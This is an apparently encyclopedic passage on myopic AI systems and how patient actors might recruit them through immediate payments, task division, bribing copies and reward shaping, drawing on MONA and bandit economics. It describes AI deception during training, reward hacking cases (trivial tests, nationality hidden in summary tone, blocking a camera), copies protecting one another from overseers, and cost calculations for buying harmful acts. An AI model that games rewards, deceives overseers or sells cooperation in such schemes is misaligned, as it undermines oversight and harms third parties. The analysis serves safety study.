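# Whether myopic AI systems are easily recruited into far-sighted agents' plans

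## Myopic AI systems and the argument that others will use them

A myopic AI system chooses actions by their near-term results and gives no weight to later ones, even if it can predict them. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building such systems because a system that doesn't care about long-term outcomes has little reason to scheme to bring them about. One objection is that a person, company or other AI system with a long-term plan could still use the myopic system, which would have no reason of its own to refuse. They could reward it immediately for actions whose effects come later, or divide the plan into tasks so short that the later effects never enter into its choices.

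### Reward, episode and horizon

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely in future. But some actions pay off only later (a chess player gives up a queen and wins ten moves on), so the method usually credits each action with the rewards that follow it as well. The standard formula for this sum, the return, appears in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay by Alex Mallen, who works at that AI safety organisation:

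Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 arriving 100 steps from now counts for about 3.7. With γ at 0.9, it counts for less than 0.001, and with γ at 0, only the first term remains.

A system's horizon is how far into the future it considers results when making a choice. Discounting gives results gradually less weight the later they come, but a designer can also set a sharp cutoff. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead at each step, so the cutoff moves forward as the agent acts.

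A myopic system's time horizon can also be fixed at the end of an episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward in training. A system that cares only about the current episode looks ahead over the whole episode at its first action and over almost nothing at its last. Redwood Research points out that episodes need not coincide with conversations or sessions. If developers grade a system separately for checking its own work, the checking is a different episode from the work, but if they give one grade to the joint product of many sessions, those sessions form a single episode. We therefore learn little from calling a system myopic unless we know how long its episodes are. A system that treats months of use as one episode could have time for elaborate schemes.

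The smallest useful example is due to Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*. There is a button. A system that presses it gets +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next one, and a system that leaves it alone gets neither. Pressing in each of ten episodes brings in 1 in the first and −9 in every other, for a total of −80, while never pressing brings in 0. If a system weighs the next episode by a factor γ, it should press when 1 is greater than 10γ, that is, when γ is below 0.1. A fully myopic system has γ = 0 and presses every time. It does so even if it knows exactly what will happen in the next episode. (Xu and Hubinger speak of a "time discount rate of zero", which an economist would read as perfect patience. They mean a discount factor of zero.)

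In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that the set-up is odd, since an action in one episode does not normally change the reward in another. The reply was that the oddness is deliberate. A patient system and a myopic one can behave identically when episodes are independent, so a link between episodes is needed to show the difference.

### Short-term training, short-term aims and long-range prediction

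Writers use "myopic" to describe both how developers train a system and what the system aims at. A system can be myopic in either sense and still be able to predict events far in the future.

Training is myopic when the feedback on an action comes immediately or within a short episode, but that feedback can still take the future into account. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes training systems on immediate scores that include an overseer's approval, which is an on-the-spot judgement of how good an action's later consequences are likely to be. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher David Lindner explained that the ordinary reward mostly evaluates outcomes, so it will often be zero for an intermediate step, which has no outcome yet. The approval covers that step's likely long-run effects. Training pushes the system to maximise the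 sum of the two at each step, while the overseer considers the long run.

Training can produce the right behaviour without giving a system the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a program earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Xu and Hubinger use "reward" for what the training environment gives a system and "utility" for what the system is internally trying to maximise. Training on short-term reward may well favour short-term utility, but it does not guarantee it.

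The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), think the link between how a system is trained and how far ahead it plans is fairly strong. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word-fragment of human text. Suppose such a model wrote "blah" over and over. The first few would be terrible predictions, but after ten or so the next "blah" would be nearly certain, and the model would score almost perfectly from then on. A model that maximised its total score over a long text might therefore write "blah" repeatedly, despite the low early scores. GPT-3 does not do this, which Barak and Edelman attribute to its being trained with each prediction scored separately. In a footnote, they allow that training in short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident.

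A reward-seeker is a system whose own aim is short-term, to score well on the current episode or action. Redwood Research separates the version that cares about the whole episode from the version that cares only about the return to the current action. When a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is usual for language models, the two behave alike because every action has the same return. They behave differently when different actions earn different rewards, because the second version does not itself care how other actions in the episode score.

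But a myopic system need not be a reward-seeker, because myopia limits how far ahead a system's aims reach, not what they are. Xu and Hubinger give the extreme case of a system that myopically pursues the goal "do not press the button". It would never press the button, and so would appear patient. Anyone who wanted to influence a myopic system would therefore need to know what it responds to, not just that its horizon is short.

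A myopic system can still predict the far future without caring about it, and this is the kind of system that matters most here. Suppose one is asked for a twenty-year investment plan and aims only to get a good rating for it today. If the rater understands investment, the system has good reason to work out what markets, taxes and inflation will do over two decades, even though it doesn't care whether the plan ever makes money. Joseph Carlsmith makes the general point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which says that myopic systems can perform sub-tasks of larger projects, including generating long-term plans. A myopic system can also have a good memory. Abram Demski's essay *Defining Myopia* notes that remembering the past and looking ahead to the future are separate abilities, and that one could want a myopic agent that remembers a great deal.

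An AI system that can think ten years ahead but is indifferent to what it foresees could be very useful to someone with a ten-year plan, while one that can't think past the end of the day would be of limited use to them.

### Why myopia looks like a safety property

The main attraction of myopia is that it may prevent deception. Suppose that a system's aims differ from its developers' aims, and that it can tell that acting on its own aims during training would lead the developers to change it. A patient system could behave well for now, even though this sets back its own aims, and wait until nobody can correct it. Xu and Hubinger describe deception as sacrificing reward now for reward later, which is the same trade as leaving the button alone, so they want systems that reliably press it. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* similarly argues that myopia seems to rule out all but the most obvious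 deception, because subtler kinds need foresight and long-term planning. Holtman observes that an agent with a horizon of N steps will never invest in new capabilities that pay off only after N steps, which makes its actions easier for overseers to interpret. He adds that mistakes in its reward function about far-off events have no immediate consequences for safety. According to Redwood Research, a reward-seeker's misbehaviour will probably show early, because the current episode is its only chance and it cannot wait for a later one. Myopia may reduce performance, so *MONA* treats the length of the horizon as a way to trade safety against performance.

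Myopia does not guarantee honesty, and Xu and Hubinger wrote their essay largely to show how the inference can fail. Suppose a system in the button game believes its predecessor in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it can conclude that the predecessor pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the predecessor presumably refrained, and it gets 0. So it may refrain, as a far-sighted system would, without caring about the future. Uncertainty about time can also make a myopic system refrain. Suppose the −10 instead falls on every step after the thousandth. A system that does not know which step it is at will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth, because the expected loss then exceeds the 1 it would gain.

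### The recruitment argument

People have long-term objectives, and Carlsmith expects them to want AI systems for long-term tasks such as running factories. If the systems are myopic, someone else has to hold the long-term aim. Ideally this is a well-meaning overseer, but the recruitment argument starts from the observation that it could be anyone.

*MONA* acknowledges that an agent that looks M steps ahead can still carry out a trick that takes more than M steps, if the groundwork for the trick happens to score well within M steps. The agent lays the groundwork by accident, and the rest of the trick then falls within the M steps it can see. *MONA* considers it highly unlikely that myopic agents would do this in the real world without explicit planning, but the planning could come from outside. A patient actor (a human, organisation or AI agent that accepts losses now for gains much later)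 could arrange for the groundwork to score well. In the button example, anyone who benefits from what happens in the next episode could offer the +1, not just the game's designer.

Recruitment, then, means getting a system to do work that serves a patient actor's long-range plan, whether or not the system knows of the plan. The argument that myopic systems are easy to recruit has five premises:

1. The system gives no weight to effects that come after its horizon.
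2. Its cooperation is therefore cheap. Its immediate price, the smallest payment now that makes it prefer the requested act to its best alternative, includes nothing for later harm.
3. A patient actor can express a long plan as a series of immediate payments or short tasks.
4. That actor can reach whatever the system responds to.
5. The system's work is reliable enough to build a plan on.

"Payment" here has a broad meaning and need not involve money. For a reward-seeker, it means reward, or a credible promise of reward that arrives in time to count. For a system that seeks its overseer's approval, a good mark is enough.

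Task division means breaking a plan into short tasks that different systems or sessions carry out separately. It can remove the need to offer any of them a special reward for helping. Suppose someone wants to control a company's payment system three years from now. They might ask one session to compare software suppliers, another to write a script that moves customer records, and a third to revise the list of who may approve transfers. Each task looks like an ordinary job and earns an ordinary score, and no session needs to know about the other two.

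The first premise is true by definition of any system that really is myopic. The others depend on how much it takes to sway the system, on the plan, and on who controls the system, and each can fail on its own. A system might take very little to sway but respond only to a score that its developers keep secure. Or the actor might have full access to the system but find its work too erratic to support three years of investment.

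A separate claim is that if a system has no long-range aims and someone else supplies them, the danger of long-range schemes passes to whoever directs the system. One can accept all five premises and still doubt this, for example on the grounds that ambitious people were there all along and a machine with no schemes of its own removes one source of danger without adding another. One can also accept the claim while thinking that recruitment is hard, if the few actors able to manage it are the most worrying ones.

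Several authors have noticed that a myopic system is open to use by others, but they draw very different conclusions. Holtman sees this as an advantage of myopia, because human opponents could exploit the weakness in an all-out fight with the system. Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), lists it among the routes to catastrophe, since humans or AI agents seeking power could sway systems that are so easy to satisfy. Barak and Edelman argue from much the same fact that humans with access to powerful short-term AI should be able to hold their own against an AI system with long-term goals.

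## What it costs to buy one action from a myopic system

Suppose that an AI system has an ordinary task in hand and someone asks it to do something else instead. If it chooses by immediate reward alone, it will switch as soon as the requested act and the payment for it together bring in more than the best alternative. The immediate price is therefore a subtraction:

immediate price = reward of the best alternative − reward of the requested act

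Any payment above this amount is enough.

Suppose the ordinary task gives a reward of 10 and the requested act gives 8, but the requested act also causes harm of 1,000, in the same units, twenty rounds later. A myopic system compares 10 with 8, so it switches for any extra reward over 2, whether the later harm is 1,000 or a million.

The price is higher for a system that treats the harm as its own loss but discounts it. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a loss twenty rounds away keeps about 36% of its weight, so the harm adds about 358 and the price is about 360. Because the discount compounds, a system can have a low price without being completely myopic. The price is about 124 with a factor of 0.9, about 13.5 with 0.8, and about 2.8 with 0.7. If the harm came after a single round, the price with a factor of 0.7 would be 702.

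Now take a system that looks as far ahead as the one asking for 360 but doesn't mind the harm, perhaps because it falls on people whose welfare has no place in the system's aims. Its price is also just over 2. One formula covers all these cases:

price = (best alternative − requested act) + w × γⁿ × H

Here H is the size of the harm, n is the number of rounds before it arrives, γ is the discount factor, and w is the weight the system gives the harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as a loss of its own). If either w or γ is zero, the harm doesn't affect the price. So foresight raises the price only if the system also cares about the later outcome.

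How easy a myopic system seems to recruit therefore depends on what it is compared with. It is far easier to recruit for a harmful act than a far-sighted system that cares about people. It is no easier to recruit than a far-sighted system that is indifferent to them, and it may be harder. If the act happens to advance the far-sighted system's own plans, that system counts the later effect as a gain and might help for a smaller offer or for nothing, while the myopic system would still have to be offered 2.

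Consequences that arrive within a myopic system's horizon affect how much reward it takes to buy an action from it. If a monitor catches one in ten such actions and deducts 500 points before the episode ends, the expected penalty of 50 raises the required reward to just over 52.

### Patient payers and myopic agents

Computer scientists have studied deals of this kind for over a decade under the name "incentivised exploration", mostly with online shops in mind. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A player chooses repeatedly among several options without knowing their average rewards, and learns about an option only by trying it. A far-sighted player will sometimes try an option that looks worse, in case it turns out to be better, while a myopic player always picks the option that currently looks best.

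Bimpikis and Papanastasiou, in *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, give the example of a customer choosing between one provider with eight good reviews and two bad ones, and another with one good and one bad. The customer picks the first, and so do later customers as long as its reviews stay good enough, so nobody finds out whether the second is better. A platform that expects thousands more customers would like someone to try the second. If customers judge by the share of good reviews and value a good experience at 1, the platform would have to pay a customer just over 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to do so.

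In *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, Wang and Huang (2018) use the same subtraction to find the smallest payment that will work, but with the agents' estimated rewards, which may be wrong. In their example, two options have true average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, but over the first twenty tries they have averaged 0.1 and 0.9. The next agent must be paid 0.8 to take the better option but will take the worse one for nothing. A recruiter could likewise pay nothing for an act that a system already overrates.

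Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out how much of the ideal result a patient payer can buy, and at what cost. Myopic agents arrive one at a time, and each takes the option with the highest expected reward plus payment. The agents and the payer have the same information about past results. The benchmark is the total discounted reward that the payer could expect by choosing the options directly. Let b be the payer's total discounted payments as a share of this benchmark, and a the share of the benchmark reward that the payer loses because the agents don't always choose as the payer would. Then the payer can keep payments to b and losses to a, whatever the options are like, if

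√a + √b > √γ

In this formula, γ is the payer's discount factor, so a value near 1 means a patient payer. The agents' discount factor is zero. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou state that the condition is also necessary, so if it fails, no payment scheme can meet both targets for some sets of options.

With γ at 0.99, a payer who spends nothing is guaranteed only about 1% of the benchmark reward. Spending 1% of the benchmark raises the guarantee to about 20%, spending 10% raises it to about 54%, and spending 25% raises it to about 75%. The payer needs a budget of about 99% of the benchmark to guarantee all of it.

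These guarantees cover the worst case, and most problems are cheaper. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) describes the hardest kind, known as "diamonds in the rough". Suppose one option safely pays 0.01 every round. Each of the others will almost certainly pay nothing, but has a tiny chance of paying a huge amount every round, so that trying one brings in an average of 0.001 immediately. A myopic agent prefers the safe 0.01. But a payer with γ = 0.99 values a reward repeated every round forever at 100 times its first payment, so the same try is worth 0.1 to the payer.

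Each try costs 0.009. Buying one in every round would cost 0.9 in total and bring in the benchmark reward of 10, while the safe option alone brings in 1. A payer with a budget of 0.1, or 1% of the benchmark, can buy a try in one round out of nine and ends up with a total reward of 2, which is the 20% guaranteed above.

The payer gets this result by choosing at random, in each round, between paying the full price and paying nothing, which leaves the agent alone. The agent would turn down an offer of half the price. *Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015), a University of Southern California article about this work, reports that discounts amounting to 20% of profit could guarantee customers 80% satisfaction. If that is read as a claim about payments and rewards, the formula supports it only for a rather impatient payer, with a discount factor below 0.8. At 0.99, guaranteeing 80% takes a budget of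 about 30%.

### How the total grows with time

Other studies drop the discounting and examine how the payer's total bill grows over T rounds. Wang and Huang found methods that keep the bill from growing faster than the logarithm of T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. They also proved that, in some cases, the bill must grow at least logarithmically for any method that reliably finds the best option. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, showed that expected payments needn't grow with T when agents' tastes vary in certain ways, because agents who like different things end up trying all the options without being paid.

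If rewards change over time, what the system has learned goes out of date, and the payer has to pay for more exploration. For this case, Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, derived upper limits on the total payment over T rounds. Depending on the payment method and the kind of change, the limits grow at rates between roughly T^(1/4) and T^(2/3). Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore multiplies the limit by roughly 6 to 100.

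Payments tail off in these models because the agents learn. The payer and the agents gain from the same rewards, so once there is enough evidence about which option is best, myopic agents choose it unpaid. A recruiter who wants an act that really does give the system less reward can't rely on this, so keeping myopic systems working on a scheme for years could be expensive. In the earlier example, the gap is still 2 after a thousand purchases, and those purchases cost at least 2,000, unless the recruiter can arrange the plan so that the system takes later steps without payment.

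*Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) describes a payer that is closer to a recruiter, because the agents don't share its aim. The payer, a platform or regulator, wants lenders or landlords to treat applicants fairly, which here means never favouring a worse applicant over a better one. The lenders and landlords care only about today's profit. If the payer sees everything the agents see, the total it must pay for fair treatment grows roughly with the square root of T.

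If the payer sees only which applicants the agents chose, and there are three or more applicants, perfect fairness costs an amount proportional to T. The payer doesn't know the agents' estimates, so it has to keep offering the largest payment that could be necessary. If the payer tolerates a limited number of unfair rounds, the cost grows only as about the square root of T. These costs arise even though the two sides' interests eventually align, because the best applicant is also the most profitable one. A recruiter with a lasting conflict of interest should expect to pay more.

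### What the models take for granted

Liu and Ratliff (2024) write in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* that most existing work assumes the agent knows the average rewards and always takes the best offer. They study agents that are still learning and sometimes experiment. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (2021) similarly calls it unrealistic to assume users always make the choice that looks best. With a less predictable agent, a payment just above the price makes the requested act more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

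In these models, payment also works only if the agent values what it is paid in. Kannan and colleagues assume that rewards and payments are comparable sums of money. Han and colleagues relax this by giving each agent a conversion ratio r, the amount of reward that one unit of money is worth to it. The price is then the gap in reward divided by r. For the gap of 2 in the example, the price is 2 if r is 1 and 20 if r is 0.1. If r is zero, no sum is enough. A reward-seeker that wants a high score and has no use for money has a ratio of zero for cash, however myopic it is. When the payer can see each agent's ratio, the best policy in this model is to pay only agents whose ratio is above a certain threshold. A recruiter with many systems to choose from could do the same, so a few systems that are cheap to recruit might matter more than the average price.

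Payment also has to depend on what the agent did. Han and colleagues show that a payer who sees only the resulting reward, and not the choice behind it, cannot steer agents towards the best options. Their example is a funding agency that can't tell whether a scientist reached a result by following an ambitious plan or by luck. A recruiter who can't check a system's work has a similar problem. Even a visible result can mislead, because payment can distort the feedback that the payer relies on. Chakraborty and Chen point to experiments in which people gave higher ratings after receiving a coupon or gift card.

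Finally, the agents in these models can count on receiving what the payer offers. A real recruiter might cheat or ask to pay later, and a myopic system might not accept a promise of later payment. But a payer who controls what the agent knows may not need to pay at all. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou take an example from earlier work in which customers arrive in turn and choose between two products. Product A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and product B's anywhere from −5 to 5. The first customer buys A, which is better on average, and the platform learns its quality. A second customer who saw this result would try B only if A's quality was below 0. Suppose the platform instead hides the result and recommends B whenever A's quality is below 1. A customer who knows this rule can work out that A is worth 0 on average in those cases, the same as B, and has no reason to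 refuse. The platform therefore gets customers to try B even when A's quality is between 0 and 1, without paying them.

The platform in that example follows a rule that customers know. If a recruiter instead lied, and the system in the first example believed that the requested act would earn it 11 rather than 8, the recruiter would not have to offer any extra reward.

### Buying from many systems at once

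A recruiter may need help from many systems, and what one of them does for the recruiter may harm the others. A copy of a myopic system with its own separate score ignores this harm when deciding how much reward to require, just as it ignores harm that comes too late to affect its score. All the copies may then accept small rewards for something they would never agree to do as a group.

Economists call this contracting with externalities, where an externality is an effect on someone outside the deal. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analysed one party making separate deals with many others. If each deal harms those who stay out, more deals are made than would be best for everyone together.

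*Naked Exclusion: Comment* (Segal and Whinston, 2000) studies a seller that asks its customers to sign exclusive contracts. A rival will enter the market only if enough customers remain free to buy from it. Each signature makes entry less likely and so harms all the customers, but the one who signs counts only their own share of the harm. A customer who expects enough others to sign to keep the rival out loses nothing by signing, and will do it for almost no payment. The seller can exploit this by offering good terms to a few customers and poor ones to the rest.

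*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes control a committee's decision at almost no cost. The method also applies to AI systems. For example, five copies of a myopic system might vote on a change to the software they run on, with three votes needed to approve it. If the change goes through, each copy's score falls by 100 before the episode ends, so even a myopic copy takes the loss into account. A recruiter promises 101 to any copy whose yes vote is decisive, and 1 to any other copy that votes yes.

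If the other four copies split evenly, a yes vote costs the fifth copy 100 and earns it 101. Otherwise, its vote doesn't affect the outcome, and voting yes earns it 1. A copy is always better off by 1 if it votes yes, so all five do. With five votes in favour, none is decisive, and the recruiter pays a total of 5 for a change that costs the copies 500. The recruiter never has to pay the 101, but the promise must be credible. If exactly three copies voted yes, all three votes would be decisive, so the recruiter needs to be able to pay 303.

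Xu and Hubinger's button game has the same structure, but the sellers are successive episodes of one system, and each harms the next. A recruiter who supplied the reward of 1 for each press would give out 10 over ten episodes, and the episodes would lose 90 between them.

Copies have a defence against being bought off one at a time that human voters mostly lack. If they reason identically, they will probably all vote the same way. A copy that took this into account would compare getting 1 − 100 = −99 if all five vote yes with getting 0 if all five vote no. It would vote no unless the recruiter offered each copy more than 100, or over 500 in total. The same reasoning could stop a system from pressing the button in Xu and Hubinger's game.

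Developers could get a similar result by giving all the copies one joint score, so that each counts the full loss of 500. The recruiter's promise of 101 would then be too small to secure a decisive vote. But a joint score would also give the copies a reason to protect one another's results, including from their overseers.

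## Turning a long-range goal into immediate rewards

Most actions in a long plan earn nothing by themselves. A company that wants to open a mine has to survey the land, buy it and obtain permits before it sells any ore. A myopic system rewarded only for selling ore would have no reason to do the survey. But if someone scores each action by how much it improves the plan's prospects, the system can carry out the plan while considering only its next score.

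Reinforcement learning researchers use scores of this kind to speed up training, a technique called reward shaping. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a program learning to balance a pole on a cart. If the program loses points only when the pole falls, it rates an upright pole and a badly tilted one equally until it learns to connect the tilt with the later penalty. Taking off points for tilt teaches it much sooner that tilting is bad.

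### A score for each step

The version of reward shaping that matters most here comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It starts from a potential function, Φ, which gives every situation a number for how promising it is. When an action takes the system from situation s to situation s′, the system gets its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

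Here γ is the discount factor of whoever has the plan. The system's own discount factor can be zero.

A good choice for Φ is a value function, which estimates the total future reward that can be had from each situation. The optimal value function assumes the best possible choices from then on. Take a plan with three steps, where completing the third brings in 100 and the first two bring in nothing. With γ at 0.9, the plan is worth 100 just before the third step, 90 just before the second and 81 at the start. Once the plan is complete, there is nothing more to gain, so the value is 0. At each stage, the system can advance or wait:

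| Stage | Value | Score for advancing | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 81 | 0.9 × 90 − 81 = 0 | 0.9 × 81 − 81 = −8.1 |
| Before step 2 | 90 | 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0 | 0.9 × 90 − 90 = −9 |
| Before step 3 | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 0 − 100 = 0 | 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 |

A myopic system compares the two scores in one row at a time and always advances. Without the extra scores, advancing and waiting would both score 0 at the first two stages, and any penalty for advancing, however small, would make the system wait.

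The zeros follow from how the score is defined. An action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to is the most the plan can still yield if the agent takes that action. The value of the current situation is the most the plan can yield with any action. The best action therefore scores exactly 0, and any other action scores below 0 by the long-run value it loses. For instance, waiting at the start delays the 100 by a round and cuts the plan's value from 81 to 72.9, a loss of 8.1. So the action with the best immediate score is also the best long-run choice, however long the plan is.

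### Who does the planning

Ng and colleagues asked which extra rewards leave the best course of action unchanged. Carelessly chosen rewards can change it. In one early experiment, a program that earned points for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the points forever. The formula for F prevents this because a system that earns points for reaching a promising situation loses them again when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the extra rewards cancel along the path, apart from the potentials at its two ends. In the example above, the extra rewards lower the total for every course of action by 81, so a far-sighted system ranks the options as before. This holds for any Φ, even a badly mistaken one. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, no other kind of extra reward for moving between situations can guarantee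 that the best course of action stays the same.

A far-sighted system can therefore do without Φ, but a myopic one gets all its guidance about the future from it. The difference is who does the credit assignment, or works out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. An ordinary learner does this itself by passing rewards backwards. In the three-step plan, it first learns that the third step is worth 100, then that the second is worth 90 because it leads to the third, and then that the first is worth 81. In fully myopic training, no reward passes backwards, so whoever sets the scores has to assign the credit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) notes that myopic training puts this burden on the user.

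A system that can look a few steps ahead needs less help. *MONA* describes a version in which the system counts its own rewards over the next M steps and relies on an overseer's judgement for anything later. If a system looks two steps ahead and will itself receive the 100, it needs help only with the first step.

The person setting the scores doesn't have to be an excellent strategist either. *MONA* includes a proof that if the scores reflect what some expert would achieve from each situation, a myopic system that follows them will do at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert advances only half the time, and so could expect to achieve about 61, 74 and 91 from the three stages. Because these numbers still rise from stage to stage, the myopic system advances at every opportunity and achieves the full 81, while the expert would achieve 61.

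But somebody has to produce the estimates, and a recruiter who can accurately value every stage of a ten-year plan has already done most of the planning. The myopic system then supplies labour and perhaps skill at the individual steps. The recruiter could also ask a myopic system for the estimates, since such systems can predict the far future, but would have to judge whether they were accurate long before the results came in.

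### What happens when the estimates are wrong

According to Brown University's slides, a terrible shaping function can waste a far-sighted learner's effort and slow its learning, but the damage is limited because the best course of action stays the same. A myopic system lacks this protection because it looks only at single steps, and the extra scores from shaping cancel only over a whole path. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive score.

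Suppose that at the start of the three-step plan, the system could also enter a dead end, which is worth nothing but which the recruiter mistakenly values at 95. Entering it scores 0.9 × 95 − 81 = 4.5, against 0 for advancing, so a myopic system enters it and the plan fails. A far-sighted system with the same scores would also count the later rounds in the dead end, each of which scores 0.9 × 95 − 95 = −9.5. Those losses have a discounted total of 85.5, which makes entering the dead end worth −81 overall, so the system would stay with the plan.

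The far-sighted system avoids the mistake only because the losses would continue after it reached the dead end. If the episode ended on arrival, the system would keep the 4.5. This is why *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires every final situation to have zero potential when episodes have a limited length.

Errors in the recruiter's values can also stall the plan even when there is no dead end. If the recruiter values the second stage at 80 when it is worth 90, then at the start advancing scores 0.9 × 80 − 81 = −9 and waiting scores −8.1, so the system never begins. Overvaluing a stage can be just as damaging. If the recruiter values the third stage at 120, the system reaches it, but completing the plan then scores 100 − 120 = −20 and waiting scores −12, so the system stops one step short of the goal.

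Longer plans leave less room for error at the beginning. In a thirty-step version with the same final reward and discount factor, the first two stages are worth about 4.7 and 5.2. Undervaluing the second by one point is enough to stop the system from starting.

A recruiter who knows the right order of the steps can avoid this problem. At the early stages, advancing beats waiting whenever the next stage has a higher number, so 1, 2 and 3 would work as well as 81, 90 and 100 in the original example. But most real plans have branches. The company with the mine might have to choose between hiring a lawyer and buying a second site. These options have no obvious order, so the company needs to know which is worth more.

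### Paying for the whole plan

The scores in the table assume that the recruiter can take points away for waiting. A recruiter who can only offer rewards must make up for the immediate reward the AI system gives up at each step. If other work earns 2 points more than each step of the plan, the recruiter must offer just over 6 points in total for the three steps.

A limited budget can be a serious obstacle because the recruiter has to pay for every step before receiving anything. In the bandit problems, even a small budget bought a share of the possible reward. Here, a recruiter with a budget of 5 can buy only two of the three steps, which may be worth nothing without the third. Such a recruiter would do better to choose a shorter plan, or one that is useful even if unfinished.

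The recruiter also has to check every step, because a system that only pretends to have obtained a permit gets the full reward if the recruiter believes it.

### The same method as a safety measure

*MONA*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, uses this method to make AI systems safer. It describes the overseer's approval as a kind of reward shaping and proves that if the approval equals the optimal value of the next situation, choosing one step at a time gives the best long-run result. The approval doesn't have to subtract the value of the current situation, since that is the same for every available action. Without the subtraction, advancing in the three-step plan would score 81, 90 and 100, and waiting would score 72.9, 81 and 90, so the gaps between them are the same as in the table.

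MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, which is getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that looks innocent and leads to a reward only later. Ordinary training encourages the early action by giving it credit for the later reward. In MONA, the overseer has to approve of the early action itself, and may see no reason to.

The DeepMind researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small environments. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. David Lindner, one of the researchers, gave Filan, the host of AXRP, the example of testing only that an empty list gives 0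 and writing code that always returns 0. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but models trained with MONA did better on a separate set of proper tests.

In the second environment, the same model had to assess loan applications without using nationality. It first summarised the application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Models with ordinary training exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. One described identical finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the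 researchers changed only the nationality, these models performed much worse. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as they could without using nationality, and the change made little difference to their performance.

The third environment was a grid on which a program pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the program should score only once, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from DeepMind's released data, that the program cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7% with ordinary training. With MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. However, the approval came from a calculation that already contained the intended solution, and the grid measured only four squares by four. According to *MONA*, a neural network learned to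 cheat in two out of three ordinary trials.

The researchers also added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the program needed to look further ahead to do the task well, and with no approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But a longer horizon also made cheating more likely. A recruiter faces the same trade-off. If the system can plan for itself, poor estimates are less of a problem, but the recruiter has less control over what the system plans.

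Heath tried replacing the ideal approval with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the score was the first estimate minus the second. The best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns against reading much into this result. The program had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, most settings had a single run, and a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Still, the result gives a recruiter some reason to expect trouble learning a usable value estimate from examples, even on a tiny grid.

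*MONA* describes several limits of its method. The method doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. It removes the training incentive for longer hacks but doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid them. It may also reduce performance, because a system won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise. *MONA* gives the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players before proving brilliant. The paper proposes the method for much more capable systems, whose strategies people may be unable to judge, and doesn't recommend it for current ones.

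The system also still has a reason to make its actions look better than they are. In the AXRP interview, Filan gave an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book and an overseer imagines how the book will turn out. The overseer might expect the book to sell well without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The system would then earn approval for starting a long-term scheme, even though it was only seeking approval for one paragraph.

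### Whose plan the system carries out

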